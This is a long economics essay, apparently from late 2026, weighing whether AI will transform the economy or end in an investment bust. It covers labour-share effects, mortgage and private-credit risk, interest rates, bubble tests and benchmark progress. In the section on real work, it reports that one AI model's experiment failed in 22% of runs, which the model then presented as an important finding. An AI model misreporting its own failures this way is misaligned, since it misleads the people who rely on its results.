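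It doesn't rule out a slump, though. Even if AI lets companies produce more, they may produce less because they can't sell the extra output. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and shareholders spend 40 cents. If the $30 million all goes to shareholders instead of workers, consumer spending falls by $15 million. Companies would have to invest $15 million more to fill the gap, which they might do during a building boom but not after it.

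In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) calculate how large the effect could be. In their example, automation cuts workers' share of income from 60% to 57% and raises what the economy could produce by 10%. The table shows the long-run results.

| | Before | Central bank keeps full employment | Central bank holds the real interest rate fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | 93 |
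| Workers' income | 60 | 63 | 53 |
| Capital owners' income | 40 | 47 | 40 |
| Employment | 100 | 100 | 87 |

Fornaro and Wolf estimate that the same technology could make workers about 5% richer or 12% poorer, depending on what the central bank does. They say their numbers are speculative and that they aren't predicting a slump.

Even so, their result weakens one of Citadel's arguments. Citadel thinks a lasting slump would happen only if AI replaced nearly all workers, governments did nothing, companies found little to invest in and computing stayed easy to expand. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, a shift of three percentage points is enough to cause such a slump if the central bank fails to respond. They agree with Citadel that good policy could prevent it.

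The policy isn't easy to carry out. Automation can raise inflation at first, because companies need fewer workers and keeping everyone employed requires lower wages relative to prices. Employers rarely cut pay, so prices have to rise. A central bank worried about inflation might tolerate unemployment instead. Later, weak spending could require an interest rate below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which make workers cheaper to employ without cutting their pay.

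#### Why companies might automate too much

Each company has little reason to consider the sales that other companies lose when it replaces workers. Suppose five companies share a market, and replacing one worker saves an employer $30,000. The worker then buys less, which costs the five companies $40,000 of profit in total, or $8,000 each. The employer still gains $22,000, so it replaces the worker, even though the five companies together lose $10,000.

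*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this problem and proposes a tax on automation equal to the harm done to rivals. In the example, the tax would be $32,000, turning the employer's gain into a $10,000 loss. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, so that fewer people lost income permanently and the tax could fall over time. The case for the tax is weaker if AI suppliers and shareholders spend most of what the workers lost.

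#### Would lower prices solve the problem?

Citrini's critics argue that its scenario ignores falling prices. The economist Brian Albrecht complains in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that the scenario stops once workers have lost their income and leaves out what people would do with much cheaper services. Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) that AI companies can't earn billions from a flood of new products unless people can afford them, so prices must fall until they can. Falling prices also make savings worth more, which encourages people to spend.

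In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas describes an exception. If the income goes to rich people who already have as much as they want, they may not buy more even at very low prices.

Lower prices also don't reduce existing debts. If wages and prices both fall by 10%, a family can still buy the same groceries, but its $400,000 mortgage doesn't shrink and takes about 11% more hours of work to repay. Cowen's argument is therefore more convincing about consumer spending than about the risk to banks.

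### How fast would workers have to lose their jobs?

American unemployment was 4.3% when Citrini published its scenario, in which the rate reaches 10.2% by June 2028. That increase would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. How fast jobs would have to be lost to reach that rate depends on how soon people find other work.

| Average time to find another job | Share of workers AI must displace each year |
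|---|---|
| Six months | 12% |
| Two years | 4% |
| Never | 2.5% |

Spending could fall sooner, since people who lose well-paid jobs and become Uber drivers earn less without counting as unemployed. But high earners usually have savings, and Citrini itself expects them to keep up their spending for two or three quarters.

Citadel expects adoption to be slower, because companies take time to reorganise and rapid automation would make computing more expensive. Companies will keep paying people to do a task if the computing for it costs more. Anthropic's costly short-notice purchases of computing support this argument for now, but it could soon weaken because the computing cost of a given task is falling quickly.

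Governments could also replace much of the lost income. Paying 10 million people $50,000 a year would cost $500 billion, about 1.6% of American GDP. Citrini points out that the government ran deficits of around 15% of GDP during the pandemic, so the money is available. But ordinary unemployment benefits replace little of a $180,000 salary and usually run out after about six months. Congress would have to pass a new law, and in Citrini's scenario it spends too long arguing over one.

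The economics writer Noah Smith is more optimistic in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*. He thinks that AI probably won't crash the economy, and that governments know what to do if it does. That knowledge helped in the pandemic, when politicians agreed that the emergency was temporary, but they may find it harder to agree on payments that could last for decades.

### Would the mortgages default?

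The mortgage step is the weakest part of Citrini's argument. The borrowers in its scenario have excellent credit records and put down 20% of the price. Someone who bought a $500,000 house with a $400,000 mortgage could sell it for $445,000 after an 11% price fall, pay 6% in selling costs and still repay the loan. The lender isn't at risk until the price has fallen by about 15%. People who bought years ago have usually repaid some of the loan already.

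Suppose borrowers nevertheless default on 5% of the $13 trillion, and lenders recover 70% of what those borrowers owe. The loss would be $195 billion, well below the $708 billion of total losses that large American banks survived in the Fed's 2026 stress test. Much of the $195 billion would fall on the government-backed companies that guarantee mortgages.

Citrini is right that this kind of default would be unusual. Before the 2008 crisis, lenders lent to people who were never likely to repay, whereas in this case they would have made sensible loans to people whose careers then disappeared. Credit scores would not predict that. The losses would be much larger if unemployment stayed high for years and house prices kept falling, because more unemployed homeowners would then be unable to clear their debts by selling their homes.

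### Software companies and their lenders

The link between AI and software debt is stronger. Software companies often charge by the number of employees who use a program, so a customer that cuts 15% of its staff may also cancel 15% of its licences. Suppose a software company has $100 million of revenue, $70 million of running costs and $20 million of interest to pay. If every customer stays but cancels 15% of its licences, and the company can't cut costs, it has only $15 million left to pay the interest and defaults.

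Citrini's main example is Zendesk, which makes customer-service software. Private equity firms bought it for $10.2 billion in 2022, using $5 billion of loans, but the default in Citrini's scenario is invented. The price was about 25 times Zendesk's yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, which implies earnings of roughly $400 million. If AI made buyers willing to pay only eight times those earnings, the company would be worth about $3.3 billion. The owners would lose their whole investment and the lenders about a third of their money, even if Zendesk's earnings had not fallen.

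Lending to this kind of company has grown quickly. Direct lending funds, a large part of private credit, have quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology companies in five years, and these loans make up about 15% of their portfolios, according to the BIS. If all those loans lost a third of their value, the average fund would lose 5%. But funds often lend to the same software company, so one default could hurt several at once.

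Investors in these funds are already nervous. Days before Citrini published, Blue Owl sold $1.4 billion of assets and froze withdrawals from one fund, and shares in other private equity firms fell (Dikshit and Chauhan (2026), in *Wall Street slips on losses in financials, tech*). The BIS reported that by June withdrawal requests were mounting at direct lending funds for ordinary savers. Some of these funds had sold assets to pay out more than their contracts required.

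These withdrawals show that investors fear losses, which may not happen. AppLovin's share price likewise fell while its profits were rising. But fear alone can cause a default, because a company that has to replace a five-year loan needs lenders who believe in its future.

A fund that lends to both software companies and data centres has some protection, since rapid adoption of AI hurts software companies but helps data centres. It could still lose on both if AI replaced the software while competition wiped out the data centres' profits.

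### Why faster growth raises interest rates

Even people and companies that AI never competes with could be affected through interest rates. A standard formula gives the rate, after inflation, in an economy without risk:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, and g is the growth of spending per person. σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years when interest rates change. People who expect to be richer save less, so the interest rate rises until enough of them prefer to lend.

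Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 0.5. If spending grows by 1.5% a year, the interest rate is 1% + 1.5%/0.5 = 4%. If AI doubles growth to 3%, the rate rises to 7%. If people are more flexible and σ is 1, the same doubling raises the rate only from 2.5% to 4%. Both increases are much larger than in Wachter and Wachter's model, where the most extreme cases add about half a percentage point.

**Bonds** would lose value, because nobody pays full price for an old bond at 4% when new ones pay 7%.

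| Years until the bond is repaid | Fall in price if rates go from 4% to 7% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 30 | 37% |

A bank with $100 of assets, $10 of capital and $30 in ten-year bonds would lose $6.30, nearly two-thirds of its capital. It would get its money back if it could hold the bonds for ten years, but depositors may withdraw their money before then. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after higher rates cut the value of its bonds and its customers rushed to withdraw.

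**Property** prices might fall too, even in a booming economy. A simple estimate of a building's value is its yearly rent divided by the interest rate minus the growth rate of rents. At an interest rate of 4%, with rents growing by 1% a year, a building that earns $20,000 a year in rent is worth about $667,000. If the interest rate rises to 7% and rent growth to 2.5%, its value falls to about $444,000. Rents would have to grow by 4% a year to keep the value unchanged, which might happen on scarce land but probably not everywhere.

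**Government debt** would at first be easier to carry, but could become harder to carry as governments refinance at higher interest rates. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP, pays 4% interest and collects just enough tax to cover its other spending. If the economy grows by 1.5% a year, the ratio of debt to GDP rises by about 2.5 percentage points a year. If growth rises to 3% and the government refinances a sixth of its debt at 7% in the first year, its average interest rate is only 4.5%, and the ratio rises by about 1.5 points. Once it has refinanced all its debt at 7%, the ratio rises by about 4 points a year. Lower tax receipts from wages would make this worse. BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026) warns that government bonds may lose value more often and more sharply.

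### Why rates might fall instead

Box C of the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes four paths for growth and the natural interest rate, roughly the rate that keeps an economy at full employment with stable inflation.

| Path | Growth | Natural interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Limited productivity boost | Higher by a constant amount | Rises |
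| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Rises, then falls below its original level |

In the last path, automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who spend less of it. Companies expect their market to shrink and decide that automating the next task isn't worth the cost. Growth then slows for lack of customers, even though the technology could have gone further. The BIS doesn't say how likely this is. The likelihood depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers, how fast competition erodes those profits and how soon AI equipment becomes obsolete.

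The reversal could hurt an insurer that promised customers 6% a year during the boom. If it could then earn only 3% on new investments, it would have to make up the difference from its own capital.

Uncertainty also lowers interest rates, because people save more when they fear a loss. Suppose spending grows by 3% a year on average, but each person faces a 95% chance of a 5% rise in their own spending and a 5% chance of a 35% fall. With the same impatience and flexibility as before, the interest rate is about 3% instead of 7%, so a small risk of a large personal loss cancels the whole effect of faster growth.

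In Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, Smith discusses why interest rates should already be soaring if AI were about to make the economy grow by 20% a year: people would be borrowing against their future wealth. Because rates are moderate, he concludes that markets expect good growth but nothing so extreme. He may be right, but rates could also be moderate if people expected an enormous boom and worried that they would be left out of it.

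### AI shares as insurance

People who fear being left out can buy AI shares. Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that this may partly explain why the shares are so expensive. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI halves your income, and an AI share pays $300 if that happens and $100 if it doesn't. The average payment is $110, but you would pay more than that because an extra dollar is worth more to you when you are poor. If it is worth four times as much, you would pay up to about $135. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though they expect to lose money on it.

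In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year that AI suddenly raises total output by half while ordinary households become 25% poorer. If this happens, dividends from AI companies more than triple, and those from other companies rise by 20%. The table shows share prices as a multiple of yearly dividends.

| Chance of this happening each year | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
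| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

Chen, an economist at the Fed, had AI agents write almost all of the paper, and warns in a preface that one proposition is wrong as written. That proposition is about whether households would block AI development, so the table doesn't depend on it.

If Chen is right, a high price for AI shares doesn't prove that investors expect high profits on average, or that they are irrational. Chen's argument also implies that good news could cause a crash. If investors became convinced that the yearly risk was 0.1% rather than 1%, AI shares in the model would fall by 61% and other shares by 26%, even though nothing had gone wrong at any company. A believable government promise to compensate people who lost income would also lower AI share prices, because investors would need less insurance.

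Such a promise would be easiest to keep when it mattered most. In one of Chen's examples, output grows tenfold but household consumption halves. If the government taxes the AI owners' gains at 30% and wastes about a quarter of the money, households still end up with 3.5 times what they had before.

Insurance may not explain much of today's prices. The richest tenth of American households own most shares, and they depend less on wages than other households. AI shares are also poor insurance if competition passes the gains to users, because a worker could then lose a job to AI while the AI company made little profit. Chen's main evidence is that the Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but he accepts that faster profit growth explains part of this.

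Chen thinks AI shares carry a premium partly because the public can't buy founders' stakes and other private holdings. Anthropic's share sale in November let the public invest in one previously private company. If Chen is right, more sales like it should reduce the premium.

### Which risks need rapid success?

Either success or a bust could make AI shares crash, drain private credit funds and weaken life insurers. Only success carries the risks that reliable borrowers permanently lose their incomes, sound companies lose their customers to AI, and long-term bonds fall in price because growth is too fast. AI shares could lose their value as insurance in either case, because that requires only a change in what people fear.

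The speed of AI's success matters because a slower change gives borrowers more time to repay their debts. If AI takes ten years to replace a software company's product, a lender with a five-year loan has a good chance of being repaid and can then refuse to lend again. If it takes two years, the loan will still be outstanding when the product is replaced. Workers likewise have time to pay down a mortgage if their occupation shrinks slowly. Gradual success would therefore avoid most of these losses, even if AI eventually changed the economy just as much.

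Rapid success is also unlikely to cause all of its problems at once, because interest rates rise most when investment is booming, which is when spending is least likely to collapse. A boom followed by a slump is more dangerous, because companies and governments refinance their debts at high rates and then find that their customers and taxpayers have less to spend.

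## Which path does the evidence point to so far?

By December 2026, AI had improved faster than most forecasters expected, but American productivity was still growing at about its usual pace. Shares in AI suppliers had fallen sharply and then rallied. These facts are compatible because a technology can improve for years before it changes the economy, and share prices depend on what investors expect.

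### How good is the technology?

The best models can now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. In December 2024, the median respondent in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers did not expect AI to do something like this until about 2054.

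In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) cites that survey and compares other forecasts with 18 months of results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
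| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most people about the first two tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

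One of Todd's own mistakes was to treat test scores as if they rose in a straight line. If a model's score goes from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it reaches 16% after two more rounds, but someone who expects two more points each round would predict only 8%.

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, slightly below the result of 40.7%. Forecasts were also too low for a test of simple computer tasks, by 13 points, and for a cybersecurity test, by 20 points.

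Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI has therefore beaten expectations on tests but not on economic output, which suggests that better test scores turn into economic gains more slowly than you would expect from the scores alone.

#### Real work

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's newest public model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. Mollick finds that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many of the tasks this definition covers.

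In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because a manager would reject or revise every piece of that work. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

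Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes how Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met its standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the gap between Anthropic's best score and 100% shrank by about half in a month. But this is a small set of tasks from one research organisation.

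The last part of that distance may matter most for the economy. Suppose an employee takes ten hours to write a report. AI drafts it in minutes, but the employee spends three hours finding mistakes and four correcting them, so AI saves only three hours. If the next model's drafts are good enough to use without checking, AI saves all ten hours, so a modest improvement in quality more than triples the time saved.

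Epoch has already removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI has mastered also makes the average score look worse.

### Has the economy changed?

American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing it grew by only 0.3%. The difference would make sense if AI were helping offices more than factories, but a single quarter's difference could have many other causes.

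Productivity rose by a less impressive 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is almost the same as the 2.2% average for the current business cycle, but below the 2.7% a year that Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculates for the period from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. The past year looks slightly worse in this comparison because it is measured from an unusually strong quarter. The faster growth began in early 2023, when few firms were using generative AI, so AI can't explain why it started.

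Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the government revises them. Growth in the first quarter of 2026 was revised from 0.8% to 0.3%, according to Quartz (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2025 from 4.9%, the figure Batten had reported, to 5.2%.

This noise makes a small effect very hard to detect. Suppose quarterly growth typically differs from its long-run average by 2.5 percentage points. Averaging growth over n quarters divides that noise by the square root of n. To be reasonably sure that growth has sped up, economists would want the increase to be at least twice the remaining noise.

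| Increase in yearly productivity growth | Data needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 25 years |
| 1 point | About 6 years |
| 3 points | 9 months |

A transformation as large as Korinek and colleagues' substantial case, in which the economy grows by more than 5% a year by 2030, would therefore show up quickly in these figures once it arrived. A gain as small as the one Acemoglu estimates might never be visible in them, so economists would have to find it by comparing firms or workers that use AI with similar ones that don't.

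#### Adoption

The adoption figures suggest that AI's effect on productivity should still be small. If the 5.7% of tasks done with AI's help take up 5.7% of working hours, and AI cuts the time they need by 27% (the saving Acemoglu assumed for labour costs), companies could produce the same output with 1.5% fewer hours. Spread over three years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is too little to detect.

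That figure is for the end of 2025, and adoption has probably risen since. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the number of businesses spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic has risen more than twelvefold. Usage and spending are good early signs of demand because they react within weeks when people find a new tool helpful, but they don't measure how much more customers produce.

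#### Jobs

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.3% in February, when Citrini published its scenario. But hiring has stalled, and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The monthly estimate has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so the number of jobs may in fact have risen.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That averages about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. If each displaced worker took two years to find another job, AI would have to displace more than 500,000 workers a month for unemployment to follow Citrini's path.

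The layoff count appears quickly, but it depends on what employers choose to announce. A company with falling sales may blame AI because that sounds better to investors. Another may use AI to avoid replacing people who leave, which eliminates jobs without layoffs. That would hurt young people looking for their first job, and it would show up in hiring figures long before it showed up in Goldman's count.

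Weak hiring also makes the productivity figures harder to interpret. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that a lack of hiring may be limiting productivity growth. But output per hour rises if a company makes the same amount with fewer people, whether they have better tools or are working harder. AI would be the more likely explanation if productivity rose most at the firms that used it most.

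Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend. For now, the building boom may be supporting more jobs than AI has visibly removed, but many of those construction jobs would disappear in a bust.

### How do economists test for a bubble?

To identify a bubble, economists have to estimate how much income an asset will produce. Nobody can know this in advance, so they combine several imperfect tests.

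#### Valuation ratios

The simplest test divides a company's share price by its yearly earnings per share. A common version for the whole market, the Shiller or CAPE ratio, uses average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (Storm, 2025) reports that this ratio passed 40 in November 2025, close to the record of 44 set in December 1999. The ratio had been above 30 in only five earlier periods since 1871, and share prices fell by 20% to 89% after each one.

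Five cases are not many, and one of those falls came with the start of the pandemic. The ratio is also a poor guide to timing. It has been above 30 since December 2023, and an investor who sold shares then would have missed a rise of about 40% over the next two years.

Using ten-year earnings also makes fast-growing companies look expensive. Suppose two companies both trade at 20 times their latest earnings. If the first company's earnings have grown by 5% a year, its price is about 25 times its ten-year average earnings. If the second company's earnings have grown by 30% a year, its price is about 50 times its ten-year average.

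Ordinary price-to-earnings ratios have a similar problem. Storm notes that Nvidia traded at more than 50 times earnings in 2025. Its revenue has since doubled. If profits per share have doubled too, an investor who paid 50 times earnings in 2025 paid 25 times what Nvidia earns now. The price was easier to justify than it looked, as long as those profits last.

#### Explosive prices

Other tests look for the way a bubble has to grow. Suppose a share's future profits are worth $60 but it trades at $100, because buyers expect to resell it for more. The other $40 is a bubble. If investors want a 10% return and there is a 20% chance each year that the bubble bursts, the $40 has to grow to $55 in any year it survives. That is growth of 37.5%, much faster than most companies can increase their profits, so the price rises further above what the profits are worth.

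Economists can look for this pattern in, say, the ratio of a company's share price to its sales. In simplified form, they estimate

next month's change in the ratio = β × the ratio now

If β is 0.05, a ratio of 10 rises by 0.5 in a month and a ratio of 20 rises by 1. A β clearly above zero means the ratio grows faster the higher it gets, which can't continue for long. Two standard versions, SADF and GSADF, repeat the estimate over many overlapping periods, which also helps date the start of a bubble. Related methods test for price swings that become more frequent as a peak approaches, or add measures of hype from news and social media.

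The weakness is that a price-to-sales ratio can also explode for good reasons. If investors realise that a company's sales are about to multiply, its share price will rise long before its sales do.

#### Cash-flow models

The third approach estimates what future profits are worth today and compares the result with the price. The simplest version values a company from its payments to shareholders, much as a building is valued from its rent. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $10 next year and they require a 10% return. It is worth $125 if the payments grow by 2% a year, $200 if they grow by 5% and $500 if they grow by 8%. An analyst who is confident of 5% growth would call a price of $300 a bubble.

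But suppose nobody knows whether growth will be 2% or 8%, and both are equally likely. The company is then worth the average of $125 and $500, or about $313. When investors find out which it is, the price either rises or falls by 60%, so even a reasonable price had a 50% chance of crashing. Consistent with this, research on past industry booms cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* found that very rapid price rises made a crash more likely but did not reliably lead to low returns on average.

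### Which parts of AI look like a bubble?

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* recommends applying all of these tests to each part of the industry separately. Its May 2026 judgements are qualitative, because it describes the statistical tests without running them.

| Part of the industry | What supports its value | What could make it a bubble | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Large sales and high margins | Investors treat profits from a shortage as permanent, or customers order more than they need | Leading firms mostly supported |
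| Cloud companies | Existing customers and other profits | Defensive spending that earns little | Leading firms mostly supported |
| Data centres | Scarce power, long-term demand | Loans that outlast the chips | Speculative projects look like a bubble |
| Model labs | Rapid growth | High computing costs, similar rival models, unclear private deals | Highly valued private labs look like a bubble |
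| Application firms | Products built into customers' daily work | Customers can easily switch | Firms with thin profits look like a bubble |

The judgement on labs needs updating for Anthropic, which has since published its accounts and sold shares to the public. OpenAI still fits that judgement fairly well because it depends on new funding. But it doesn't fully meet the description of a "fragile bubble", the most serious of the paper's four labels. That label also requires worsening finances, and OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue has been shrinking.

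The clearest signs of excess are among start-ups. Storm cites Safe Superintelligence, which had no product or revenue when it raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. Investors might still be right to pay that price for a small chance of an enormous success, but a cash-flow model is little help in judging it when the company has no revenue.

### The fall in AI shares in 2026

Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November 2026. Schmedders notes that AI shares rallied at the end of November. For scale, the seven largest American technology companies were together worth $22.2 trillion in October 2025.

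But investment had not collapsed. During the same months, the labs' revenue grew by nearly half, Nvidia reported record sales, and the biggest data-centre builders mostly raised their spending plans. The fall therefore reflects a change in investors' expectations, or in the return they demanded, more than any shortage of customers so far.

A small rise in the required return can cut prices a lot. In the cash-flow example with 5% growth, raising it from 10% to 10.5% lowers the company's value by 9%, even though its profits are unchanged. Central banks had been raising interest rates during 2026, which could explain part of the fall. Schmedders attributes a later drop in AI bond prices to the huge amount of new debt on sale, which is also a different cause from customers failing to pay.

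Large share price falls also happen to companies that later succeed. Nvidia's shares lost about two-thirds of their value between November 2021 and October 2022, just before the AI boom began. The rally is not conclusive either, since the Nasdaq rose by about 40% in the spring of 2001 and then fell well below its earlier low. The episode does show that investors can withdraw support from AI suppliers quickly, which matters most for companies that need new money every few months.

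### The sceptics' best case

Storm made one of the most detailed cases for a bust in December 2025, predicting that it would come "rather sooner than later". He gave four reasons:

1. AI companies' revenue will never repay $5 trillion of data centres, because customers won't pay enough, the cost of running the models rises faster than revenue, and Chinese competition pushes down prices.
2. Companies will have to borrow enormous sums to buy chips that may be obsolete in two or three years.
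3. Shortages of workers, equipment and grid connections will stretch the time needed to build a large data centre from about two years to perhaps seven or more.
4. Making models bigger is producing smaller and smaller improvements. Language models match patterns without understanding the world, so they will keep making errors and never become trustworthy.

Later progress has badly weakened the fourth claim. Storm relied partly on a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, who found that leading models could not solve the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, even when given the method. Little more than a year later, OpenAI's agents produced their computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Models still make errors, as Epoch's tests show, but they have improved far beyond the limit Storm described.

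Storm also argued that specialised tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, would repay their cost but general models would not. That distinction has weakened as general models have become useful for research, though a smaller, specialised model may still be cheaper for a narrow task.

The claim about running costs was fair when Storm made it, but Anthropic's revenue has since overtaken its spending on computing. OpenAI's losses still exceed its revenue.

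Construction has been faster than the third claim implies, although Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast because suppliers were late. The third claim also conflicts with the first, because if companies can't build enough data centres, computing stays scarce and the owners of finished ones can charge more. Delays mainly hurt those still building. A developer that has borrowed $10 billion at 7% pays $700 million a year in interest while the site earns nothing.

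The claims about finance have held up much better. Borrowing has grown very quickly, as Storm predicted, and open models from China and elsewhere have stayed only a few months behind the leaders. These claims could hold even if AI works well. In their strongest form, they imply that faster technical progress could leave investors worse off, because rivals soon copy each advance, competition passes the savings to customers, and better chips make the old ones obsolete before their owners have repaid the loans.

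The best reply is that demand may grow faster than prices fall, as it did in 2026. Revenue would have to keep growing quickly for several more years to cover what companies are spending, and one very good year isn't enough to tell whether it will. Customers have been willing to pay, contrary to what some sceptics expected, but companies could still build too many data centres and take on too much debt to finance them.

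### What to watch

Some of the indicators below are better at detecting a transformation and others at detecting a bust. A transformation and a bust can happen together, so a reading that fits one doesn't rule out the other.

| Indicator | If AI transforms the economy | If investment goes bust | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work at a professional standard | Models pass more tasks every few months | Progress stalls, or continues while prices collapse | None of six models met Epoch's standard, but the best score rose |
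| Productivity growth over a year | Several points above 2% | Near 2% if AI stalls, possibly higher if only AI prices collapse | 2.1% |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Rises several-fold | Stops rising if AI stalls | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Unemployment | May rise while output grows quickly | Rises while output falls or stalls | 4.0%, with weak hiring |
| Labs' revenue | Keeps growing quickly, unless prices collapse | Growth falls well short of plans | Up by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026 |
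| Spending by the biggest builders | Stays high or grows | Companies cancel projects | Up 84% in a year at four of them |
| Share prices compared with earnings | High at first, then earnings catch up | Prices fall and earnings disappoint | CAPE above 40 in November 2025 |
| Market value of AI suppliers | Large swings around growing profits | A lasting fall, followed by falling orders | Down $4.2tn from June to mid-November, then a rally |
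| Access to new funding | Open to companies with paying customers | Closed even to some sound companies | Record share sale by Anthropic, but yields of about 15% on some CoreWeave bonds |
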